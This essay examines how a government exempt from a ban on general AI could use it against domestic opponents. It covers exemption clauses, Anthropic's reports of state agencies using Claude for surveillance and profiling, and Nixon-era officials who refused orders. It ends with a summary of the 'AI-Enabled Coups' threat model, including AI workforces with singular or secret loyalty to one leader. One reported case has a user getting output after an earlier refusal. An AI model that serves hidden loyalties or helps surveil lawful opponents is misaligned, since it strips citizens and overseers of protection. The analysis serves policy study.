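# Government use of exempt general AI against domestic political opponents

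## What a government exemption from an AI ban would allow

A ban on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a law that forbids people to build, own or use AI systems above some level of ability. Most people who propose one fear that humans could lose control of such systems, or that a few companies could gain too much power through them. A government exemption lets the state, or one part of it such as the army or an intelligence service, keep doing what the law forbids everyone else to do. States have long reserved machine guns and atomic weapons for themselves in this way. An exemption for AI raises a problem in domestic politics, because the people who direct the state also compete in elections and could study opposition parties with the same software used to study foreign military commands.

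General AI means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work and carry out long tasks with little supervision. For example, a system told to prepare a lawsuit might work for weeks, finding the documents and drafting the filings. Tool AI, such as a document translation program, handles only narrow tasks, or only answers and advises, and pursues no goals on its own. An exempt system is a general AI that a government may build or use although the law forbids it to others, such as a defence ministry's model of a type that no company may train.

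The incumbent is the person, party or coalition that holds executive power, such as a prime minister and her cabinet. A domestic opponent is a rival politician, party, journalist, activist, official, judge or voter inside the country who lawfully opposes the incumbent. This includes an editor who prints embarrassing government contracts but excludes a group that plans bombings. The custodian is the body that physically holds a system and decides who may use it and for what. If an intelligence agency keeps a model in its own data centre and issues the logins, the agency is the custodian, even if a company trained the model.

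### Exemption by user, by purpose and by licence

The simplest way to exempt a government from a ban is to name it in the law. The 1986 U.S. federal ban on newer machine guns exempts possession "by or under the authority of" the United States, a state, or any of their departments. The exemption depends only on who holds the weapon. An AI ban with the same kind of exemption would let any government body hold general AI and would not limit whom it could use the AI against.

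Any limit on domestic use would then have to come from other law. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution authorises it, and the Constitution protects speech and restricts searches. But another federal statute lets the Secretary of Defense make military equipment available to civilian police. Congress wrote both statutes with soldiers and vehicles in mind. Soldiers enforcing the law are easy to see, and a borrowed truck still needs a police officer to drive it. A general AI system does much of the work itself, so borrowing one may be all the police need.

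A drafter can also exempt a purpose, typically military, defence or national security. The ordinary rules still cover any other use, so there is at least a legal barrier to using a system at home that the army bought for foreign defence. This barrier is weaker for general AI than for most weapons. A radar that tracks bombers cannot read a journalist's email, but a general AI that reads a foreign ministry's email can do so without being rebuilt, as soon as somebody gives it access to the journalist's account. The barrier therefore depends on how officials classify the task, and those officials usually work for the incumbent.

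Under a licence model, the law bans general AI for everyone, and an authority grants permission case by case. A licence can carry conditions that a general clause cannot, such as barring the agency from feeding in data about residents, requiring a log of every instruction, or naming the officials who may log in. The authority can also revoke the licence. These safeguards depend on a licensor that can refuse the government. The Atomic Energy Act, the best-known American precedent, offers little assurance of this because the president both grants permission and heads the government that receives it. The Act makes it unlawful for "any person" to produce or possess an atomic weapon, except as a separate section provides. That section lets the government produce such weapons with the president's express consent, which the president must give at least once a year.

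### Two European texts

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, forbids certain practices and puts duties on those who make or use risky systems, but it does not ban general AI. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Because the exemption depends on purpose, it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

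Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their political opinions. A security service that used such a system exclusively for national security would not breach the Act, but it might well breach its country's constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights.

The safeguard against a slide from foreign defence to home use is the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3). Recital 24 explains it (recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law, and judges use them to interpret it). Anyone who uses a military system for other purposes, such as law enforcement, must comply with the Act, even if the use is temporary. Suppose an army uses a model to read foreign intercepts. If the police borrow the model to investigate the organisers of a protest, they must comply with the Act. But if the domestic intelligence service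 runs it on the same organisers and files the case under national security, the service is exempt on the wording of Article 2(3).

It is uncertain how closely a court could examine a government's claim that its use of AI is for national security and therefore excluded from the EU's AI Act. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state as its sole responsibility. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case on telephone and internet records, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. However, that case concerned duties on telecommunications companies under a different law, while the AI Act's exclusion is written into the Act itself.

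The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(2) lets a state exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", which is looser than the AI Act's exemption for systems used "exclusively" for such purposes. Unlike the AI Act, however, the convention exempts these activities on the understanding that they comply with international human rights law and proceed "with respect for its democratic institutions and processes". This condition comes closest to addressing an incumbent who uses a security tool against the opposition. It is weak, though, because the convention sets up no court of its own to hear complaints that a government has ignored it, and Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence unconditionally.

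### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most prominent proposal for a ban in the United States has, on its face, no exemption. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, states that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent systems and names no exception for the military, intelligence agencies or anyone else. The bill would also prohibit acquiring and distributing such systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and owning or funding them, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

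The summary does not settle whether the ban would bind a federal agency. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government itself, unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in 2019, when it held that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use a procedure for challenging patents. "Entity" is a broader word, and a court could well read it to include an agency. The answer depends on how the bill defines the two words.

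The penalties suit companies better than government departments. Entities face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which HK01 describes as loss of the right to operate, forced dissolution and seizure of assets. A court seems unlikely to impose this on the Department of Defense. The prison terms of up to 20 years apply, according to Tom's Guide, to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly, and an intelligence official does not clearly fall into either group. Sanders and Casar compare these terms with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which the government kept for itself the right to build.

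None of this amounts to an exemption. The sponsors also want to use international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", so they are unlikely to intend to let the Pentagon build it. They seem to be proposing a ban for everyone, though it is unproven whether the ban would bind the government.

It is also unclear how much general AI the permanent ban would cover. On 3 September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow human governments. The one-page summary is broader, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The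 summary's wording would ban a general AI about as capable as a good civil servant, but the press release's wording probably would not, unless the AI had one of the dangerous abilities that the sponsors list separately.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that that list includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Sanders and Casar also include "unauthorized cyberattacks" among the dangerous capabilities that a new federal department should see removed. The word "unauthorized" leaves room for authorised cyberattacks, and in practice the state authorises those. Their definition of superintelligence also covers systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". That protects the government from AI, but an incumbent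 who uses AI to stay in office has no need to overthrow a government he already runs. A court might still accept that he undermines it.

The House bill would pause work on AI systems short of superintelligence, then require a licence for it. The threshold is 10²⁵ computing operations in training, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the secretary of a new department would adjust it every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model) until the department had its staff and rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval. HK01 reports that the president would appoint the secretary. If government agencies also had to apply, one of the president's appointees would rule on requests from the others, which is close to the arrangement for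 atomic weapons.

In September, the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) in the Los Angeles Times. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, HK01 reports, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, asked her party to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress. President Donald Trump can still veto the bill. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in 2027. They could then state explicitly that the ban binds federal agencies, and others could ask for an exemption.

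### State projects in two campaigners' plans

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that states should stop short of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and should develop tool AI instead. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His main proposal is a cap on the computing power used to train and run a system, which would apply equally to companies and government ministries. Systems above the cap would be prohibited until states agreed internationally to raise it.

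*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would have states prohibit superintelligence for a period and then set up one international laboratory by treaty for the most advanced work. The exemption would go to a body of many governments, so no single incumbent would be in charge of the laboratory. Neither plan should count as a proposal to ban general AI for everyone except a national government. An incumbent could still gain from the ControlAI plan if his country dominated the laboratory or could use its results at home.

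### Why exempt a government at all

Rivalry between states is the reason politicians give most often. Roll Call reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and presented the contest as one with China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. An exemption looks like a compromise because companies would stop while the armed forces kept pace with Beijing. There is already some institutional interest in this. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) would require the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence. According to a summary on the tracking site LegisTrack, another bill would require developers to hand over code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request,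 and would have Congress consider intervention at the national level if AI approached superintelligence.

Rivalry with a foreign power is a serious argument for the exemption as long as that power keeps building general AI. An agreement that both sides could verify would greatly weaken this argument, which is why Sanders and Casar want to pursue one. But even without an agreement, the argument supports using general AI only against foreign powers.

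Another reason for an exemption is defence against illegal systems. If a criminal group or a defiant company builds what the law forbids, a government with only tool AI may be too slow to find it or stop it. The Sanders–Casar bill relies instead on ordinary enforcement, under which the department would monitor the leading systems throughout their life and could order a dangerous one disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. This seems adequate for a system in a known data centre inside the country, but much less so for one that has copied itself elsewhere or runs in a country where an American order has no effect.

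Another argument for an exemption is secrecy, since a regulator that examines a military system learns what it can do and where it fails, which would be useful to an enemy. Recital 24 of the AI Act similarly cites the special nature and operational needs of national security work. But the same secrecy would hide a search through an opposition party's donors, and without outside regulators, the remaining rules are largely the executive's own, which it can change quickly. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump replaced his predecessor's directive, which centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards, with one that tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Some Democrats in Congress want to put limits into statute, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*,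 but the bills it covers concern weapons.

The main reply to these reasons is that if a ban binds everyone else, no one in the country can match the incumbent government's AI. Without a ban, if a ministry used general AI to comb through tax records and open a thousand investigations at once, lawyers, newspapers and political parties could use comparable systems to answer the ministry's letters, check its claims and notice the pattern. Under a ban with an exemption, they would have only tool AI and their own labor. Independent researchers also could not build a similar system to find out what the government's system could do.

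An executive branch can create part of this gap without any ban. That same June, according to Lau and colleagues, the administration used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two of its models from the public, and asked its competitor OpenAI to limit a new model family to vetted partners. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

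Under an exemption, a government's domestic opponents would have no general AI to match its own, but this does not by itself show that an exemption is worse than no ban. Opposition parties in democracies own no tanks, and they are protected from the army mainly by the law, the courts and the soldiers who would have to drive the tanks. An open market would not give every opponent equally capable AI either, since general AI costs money and the incumbent's richest friends could buy more of it. An exemption does make opponents depend more on the courts and on the people who carry out orders, but general AI could do much of those people's work.

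The three reasons are also compatible with a much narrower clause than the existing ones. A legislator could accept all three, exempt foreign defence and the pursuit of illegal systems, and in the same clause make it a crime to use an exempt system against anyone for lawful political activity. Neither European text includes such an offence.

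## How a government could use general AI against its opponents

A law that made it a crime to use an exempt system against lawful opposition would have to cover more than spying. An incumbent who wants to hurt his opponents needs data about people and a way to link it to names. He then has to identify his opponents, decide what to do to each of them, and carry it out. Secret police forces did this with paper files and informers, but they needed enormous staffs. General AI could do much of that work, though at some steps bad data would still limit it or people would have to act on its output.

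No country has yet passed a ban on general AI with an exemption for its government, so the evidence comes from weaker AI that companies already sell. The most detailed source is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report on misuse of its AI model, Claude. In one part, Anthropic says that between January and July it caught state agencies, their contractors and spyware companies using Claude for surveillance.

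### Gathering data

Any government already holds tax returns, business licences, benefit claims and border records, and with a warrant it can demand much more. In the United States, it can also buy commercially available information, which is personal data, such as location or browsing histories, sold by data brokers. Brokers get this data from phone apps and web browsers and sell it to advertisers. They also sell it to police departments and federal agencies, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). In March 2026 a senator asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to promise that the bureau would not buy Americans' location data. Patel declined, and confirmed that the bureau buys commercially available information.

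Agencies buy this data without a warrant because they read the Constitution as not requiring one. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that under the Fourth Amendment the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a phone's past location records from the phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as covering data it buys, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data*. Under a 2015 change in the law, federal agencies are also not supposed to collect Americans' data in bulk, but some bought it instead, according to KIOS. ODNI (2022), a report by advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, found that the agencies' own rules regulate bought data less strictly than other information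 (quoted by the privacy group EPIC).

AI changes what a government can learn from such a purchase. A single location record shows only that some phone was on a certain street at seven in the evening, but thousands of records together can show that the phone's owner goes to opposition meetings and then visits a journalist. An analyst could piece that together for one suspect, but no agency could afford to do it for everybody in the database, and this protected most people whose data the government had bought. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, by Bang and Gallagher, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in February 2026 that powerful AI can automatically turn the scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". Amodei was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time and had a position to defend, but the dispute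 itself suggests that officials see the same potential. The article cites a New York Times account that Anthropic agreed to the use of its technology on classified foreign-intelligence material but balked at its use on bulk commercial data about Americans.

Intelligence agencies face some limits on the data they buy. The DIA kept location data from inside the United States in a separate database, which staff could search only if the agency's general counsel, oversight office and senior leaders agreed. They agreed five times in two and a half years, Biometric Update reports. A newer policy for all the intelligence agencies, amended in February 2025, sets approval and reporting requirements for sensitive data, according to AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. But the executive can rewrite these rules, and it is also making the data easier to use. The Intercept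 (2025) found contract documents for a central portal that would give the intelligence agencies access to it. Police forces are harder to assess. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, notes that the intelligence agencies published their first report on data purchases in September 2026, and argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases too.

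Bought data is also often wrong. Tracey Reed, a nonprofit worker in Oregon, obtained the 58-page file that the broker Acxiom held on her, which covered her income, education, shopping and charitable giving. She said much of it was incorrect (Lecher 2026, *Who’s buying your personal data*). An AI that summarises such a file will produce a fluent but partly false biography.

General AI can also build the tools that collect the data. In the Mali case, Anthropic reports that one person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineering workforce to build a platform, Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and takes in call records, text messages and voice calls. In the past, a project of this size would have needed a team of engineers or a foreign supplier.

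Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records. Lakana 360 has a component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. According to Anthropic, this component lost its warrant requirement "at the operator's request", where "operator" apparently means the person using Claude, not a phone company. The requirement is now off by default, and the component has no limit on how long it keeps data. Without any repeal of the law, an officer can type in a phone number and get a dossier with no prompt for a court order.

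### Linking the data to people

Brokers usually sell location records without names. But few people share both a home and a workplace, so knowing where a phone spends nights and working days is nearly enough to identify its owner, and police can buy tools that show both places, KIOS reports. The advisers conceded in their 2022 report that it is often possible to identify people in "anonymized" data by using other purchased data, as quoted in the Libertarian Institute's *US Intel Community Buying Swaths of Commercial Data, Replicating Mass Surveillance Program* (2023). They also warned that such data can identify people who attend protests, according to CBS News.

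Older software links records well when they share an exact detail, such as a phone number or date of birth, but does badly when a person uses a nickname on one site, another alphabet on a second and a cousin's phone number elsewhere. General AI can read the accounts and judge whether they belong to the same person. Anthropic describes a Chinese operation that extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then used Claude to match identities across platforms and profile Uyghurs in Syria. Two Iranian units used Claude to build tools for a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman has a tab marked "action" and holds their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

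Linking does not require advanced AI, though. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six existing systems: American number-plate cameras, British facial recognition vans, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, the Israeli army's Lavender targeting system, a police platform in Xinjiang, and Sfera, which lets passengers pay with their faces in the Moscow metro. Using published sources, they followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, and looked for features that help authoritarian practices. They found no clear split between democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. Agencies joined up databases, regulators left gaps, and users ignored safeguards under both kinds of government.

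Moscow's Sfera system shows how a government can use linked databases against its opponents. The city presented Sfera as a modern way to pay fares, but it draws on public-service and passport databases. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests.

Sania and colleagues conclude that the harm does not depend on highly capable models and needs attention now, whatever happens with more advanced AI. Their evidence supports this, because Sfera needed only face matching and access to other databases. A ban on general AI would therefore leave much of the danger in place, with or without an exemption. The study cannot show how often such systems do harm, since it covers only six cases and leaves out features that might protect people. Keeping databases separate might be one such protection. If a tax office may not share its files with the police, both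 can learn less. Errors are another obstacle to linking databases. Sania and colleagues cite reports that American law enforcement databases are often out of date or wrong, and joining them to others spreads the mistakes.

### Inferring views and ranking people

Brokers already sell guesses about what people think. Lecher found that Acxiom says it can deduce political leanings and makes predictions in more than 3,000 categories, many of them on a scale up to 100. A conventional model of this kind predicts only what it was trained to predict. With general AI, an official could describe a new kind of opponent in a sentence, such as civil servants who seem unhappy with a minister, and get a ranked list without training a new model. Sauvik Das, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bang and Gallagher that research has shown language models can infer a person's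 likely political orientation.

Several of the cases in Anthropic's report involve this kind of sorting. An account that Anthropic links to the surveillance vendor S2T fed Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and got back each author's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating. One of the Iranian units analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The same unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, but that figure covers all its work and doesn't measure Claude's contribution.

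The Chinese religious affairs case is more informative about how much labour AI can save. Anthropic reports that an intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes one operator doing the work of "a team of analysts", so the size of the saving is uncertain. But even replacing one team with one operator is a large saving, and the unit achieved it with a commercial product.

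A long list of rankings can still be inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a Journal of Democracy article, that people who know the state is watching use coded language, switch platforms or leave their phones at home. A model trained on last year's behaviour then looks for signs that careful opponents no longer give. Local officials also distort the data by reporting too few threats when their superiors want calm and too many when they want vigilance. General AI can learn new slang faster than a police department can, but it has no data on conversations held in person with no phone in the room.

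Amsterdam's welfare model shows how a government can find such faults before they do much damage. In testing, the model was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch citizens. Sania and colleagues report that it also performed worse than the system it was meant to replace, and that the city dropped it. The test results were reliable because outsiders helped evaluate the model. A security service that secretly ranked the incumbent's opponents would have no outside evaluators and would have trouble defining a correct answer.

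### Choosing a measure

Once an incumbent has a list of opponents, he can have them watched, audited, prosecuted, smeared or frightened. General AI could help him choose which of these to use on each person. The Chinese religious affairs unit's templates required an entry for leverage that could be used against each target. In another Chinese case that Anthropic describes, a police academy student used Claude to name ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", after the model had refused an earlier request. Under the plan it produced, officers would stop some from filing petitions, summon some for coercive interviews, and closely watch the movements and messages of others. Anthropic does not report that any of the ten were arrested.

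Selective audit or prosecution is probably the measure that suits an elected incumbent best, because each case can be legally sound. Tax and campaign finance laws are complicated, and many people who run a business or give money to politicians have broken some rule by accident. Auditors can read only a small fraction of returns closely, but a general AI could read every return filed by the opposition's donors and find real mistakes in many of them. The incumbent would be abusing power by choosing whose returns to read, and nobody would have to invent evidence.

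Such a choice is hard to challenge in American courts. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before a court will order prosecutors to open their files. A defence team with its own general AI might find those people in public records, but a ban that exempts the government would deny it that help. Government use of AI to audit opponents remains a prediction, since none of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involves audits, but it requires only reading documents and comparing them with rules.

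Smear campaigns are better documented. Anthropic links an influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. Through one account, a user ran about 300 fake influencer profiles, set up a front organisation under the identity of a real Swiss one, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. The targets were foreign, but the same methods could be used against a domestic newspaper. It is less clear whether they would persuade anyone, since Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached their intended audience and found no evidence of broad public attention.

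Intimidating someone requires knowing what they fear losing. In the Syrian operation, the user looked for Uyghurs who still had family in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that only someone who coordinated with China's domestic security services could act on this information. A private blackmailer with the same AI would be much less frightening, because he could not detain a target's relatives. This is a large part of why an exempt system in a government's hands differs from an equally capable one in a company's.

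### Carrying it out

Audits, lawsuits, smears and threatening letters are mostly text. A general AI could in principle handle such a case from the first search to the final letter, and current models already do long stretches of similar work. The user who recruited informants in Syria spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect, translated the replies, and formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer. A Chinese cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

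Arrests are different because police officers have to make them. In Xinjiang, cameras and sensors collect enormous amounts of data on Uyghurs, but the police detain people based on fairly simple rules, according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite. Crude software was enough because the state had the officers and the camps. In Iran, surveillance cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition. A list of names is much less useful to an incumbent whose police will not shoot or make unlawful arrests. General AI therefore helps a government more with measures that need only paperwork than with those that need force.

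Courts can also block a measure, though often too late. Moscow's metro surveillance identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

### How far the Anthropic cases reach

The figures for Mali, China and Iran all come from Anthropic's account of its own users. Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts it banned, and a company that sells AI has reasons to look vigilant. But Anthropic also admits several failures of its own safeguards, which pure publicity would probably leave out, and says its findings on the S2T platform match a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it would miss any government that uses another model.

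None of these three governments is a liberal democracy. The cases show what officials can do with AI when courts, newspapers and opposition parties are weak, but they are weak evidence of whether a government would try it where those institutions are strong. Two examples from the United States are relevant, though neither involves general AI. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has stepped up surveillance of protesters and of people who record federal agents, KIOS reports. Police who search the American number-plate network must log a reason, but investigators found that the entries were often too vague to audit, according to Sania and colleagues.

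The systems in Anthropic's report were not exempt general AI either, because people directed them, often task by task, and the company could close their accounts. They also weren't the best available. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that all of the surveillance cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus versions of Claude rather than the newer Fable or Mythos class. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target. An exempt system would probably do more by itself, and no company could switch it off if the government held it. Even Anthropic's ban had little effect in Mali, where the platform runs on other models on local machines.

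### Errors and intimidation

A government that searches a whole population for hidden opponents will make many mistakes. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and 10,000 of them quietly organise protests. If a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, identifies 95% of the organisers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will wrongly flag about 500,000 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
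|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 499,500 | 9,490,500 | 9,990,000 |
| All adults | 509,000 | 9,491,000 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 509,000 people, and under 2% of them are organisers. Because only one adult in a thousand is an organiser, most of the people flagged are not organisers, even though the classifier catches a high share of organisers and wrongly flags only a small share of everyone else.

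Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same argument with a program that is 99% accurate and a population in which one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. Only about one in a hundred people the program flagged would be a threat. The government can then ignore the alerts, or act on them and anger innocent people. If it has analysts check each alert, it loses the speed it bought the software for. If it sets a stricter threshold, it misses more genuine threats. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

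The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because a government could reduce the error rate by running a second check on everyone the classifier flags. At an hour per file, about 300 human analysts would need a year to check all 509,000 files. General AI could do it much faster. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 34,000 people, more than a quarter of them organisers. In practice, the two checks would share some mistakes, so general AI would weaken the objection but not remove it. For example, a caterer who works at every opposition meeting would look like an organiser in the location data on both checks.

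An incumbent may also not need to identify every organiser. Suppose a stricter classifier catches only 30% of the organisers but wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other people. It would produce about 4,000 names, three-quarters of them correct. Missing the other 7,000 organisers, the blind spot that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, could be fatal for a dictator who fears an uprising. But identifying 3,000 may be enough for an incumbent who wants to disrupt a campaign until election day.

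The error problem hardly arises for party leaders, editors, judges and registered donors, because their identities are public and the government doesn't need a classifier to find them. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, and limit their claim to searches through millions of ordinary people. Their argument is therefore some reassurance for anonymous volunteers but almost none for opposition candidates.

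Another reply is that intimidation can work despite the errors, or even because of them. If half a million people might be on a list, and nobody knows what puts a person there, many will stay away from meetings to be safe. Anastasopoulos and Lian largely agree. They say intimidation makes people comply well beyond what the state can monitor, and call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates can never tell whether the guard is watching. But they think the effect is fragile, because frightened people hide their grievances, so the ruler does not see trouble coming, and because fear can turn into anger once the public sees the system fail.

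Their main example is China's Health Code, the pandemic app that gave each person a green, yellow or red status. It sent people into quarantine by mistake, with no workable way to appeal. Resentment at such controls contributed to the protests of November 2022, after which Beijing dropped most of the restrictions. This is good evidence that errors on a national scale can harm even a powerful government. An elected incumbent should fear them more. In the example above, the people wrongly flagged make up 5% of all adults, enough to swing many elections against the incumbent if they find out.

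Other cases suggest that intimidation can work. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned the health codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian count this as a failure because it exposed the system as a political tool, but the officials seem to have got what they wanted that week. Sania and colleagues report that, shortly before large holidays, Moscow police arrested people who had joined earlier protests, although no protest was under way. In both places the authorities already knew whom they wanted to stop, so the difficulty of predicting rare events did not hinder them.

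An elected incumbent would therefore do better to target a few prominent people than to flag opponents en masse. A few dozen audits of well-known donors, each based on a real mistake in a tax return, would produce almost no false positives and could still scare off thousands of smaller donors. The backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe came mostly from systems that interfered with the daily lives of millions. Voters would be much less certain to turn on a government over a few dozen individually correct audits.

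## Officials who refuse, and what changes when AI does the work

An incumbent who wants to audit his opponents' donors needs tax officials willing to do it. President Richard Nixon could not count on them. In September 1972, two months before the election, his counsel John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of several hundred people to investigate. Most were staff of the Democratic candidate, George McGovern, or donors to his campaign. Walters told Dean that investigating them would make the Watergate burglary look like a "Sunday school picnic". He took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to a congressional committee, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had acted on it.

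In 1971, before he appointed Walters, Nixon told aides that he wanted an IRS commissioner who would go after his enemies and leave his friends alone. The agency did not always resist such demands. In the summer of 1972, after pressure from the White House aide John Ehrlichman, IRS officials questioned the Democratic Party's chairman, Lawrence O'Brien, about his taxes, but they found nothing that Nixon could use.

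### Refusals in 1973 and 2004

In October 1973, Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, demanded recordings Nixon had made in his office. Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Cox, and Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, next in line, fired Cox that evening.

Nixon therefore needed only one of the three officials to comply. But the resignations caused a public outcry, and within two weeks he had to accept a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Jaworski won a Supreme Court ruling for the recordings in July 1974, and Nixon resigned in August.

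In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials refused, out of public view, to certify a surveillance programme as lawful. President George W. Bush had authorised the programme after the attacks of September 2001, allowing the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone and internet communications without the court orders that a statute normally required. The department had regularly certified it until Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that part of it had no legal basis. The executive branch treats that office's opinions as binding. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the certification. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside for a signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme without the department, but agreed to change it when Comey, the FBI's director Robert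 Mueller and others prepared to resign.

By then NSA staff and telephone companies had run the programme for more than two years, relying on a secret opinion that an earlier lawyer in Goldsmith's office had written. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk but resumed in July under an order from the secret surveillance court. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, from the New York Times.

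These cases show that a refusal can stop an abuse when the official holds a post the leader can't easily bypass, as Walters did. A refusal can also cause enough political damage to make the leader back down, as Nixon did after Cox's dismissal. The cases do not show that officials usually refuse. Historians know about reported refusals, but not about every order that an official quietly obeyed. They also cannot count the orders that leaders never gave because they expected a refusal or a leak.

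### Replacing the people who might refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and workers. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. Power is spread across society today because leaders need so many people's cooperation. AI that outperformed human experts could do those people's work, and a leader could have it built to obey him alone. Its loyalty would come from its training, so he would not have to win and keep it as he does with human officials.

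Davidson and his co-authors describe three risk factors. Singular loyalty means the AI workforce in a ministry or an army openly puts one leader's orders first. Secret loyalty means the AI appears to serve the institution but works for somebody else. Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable systems, for example to plan political strategy or break into computers.

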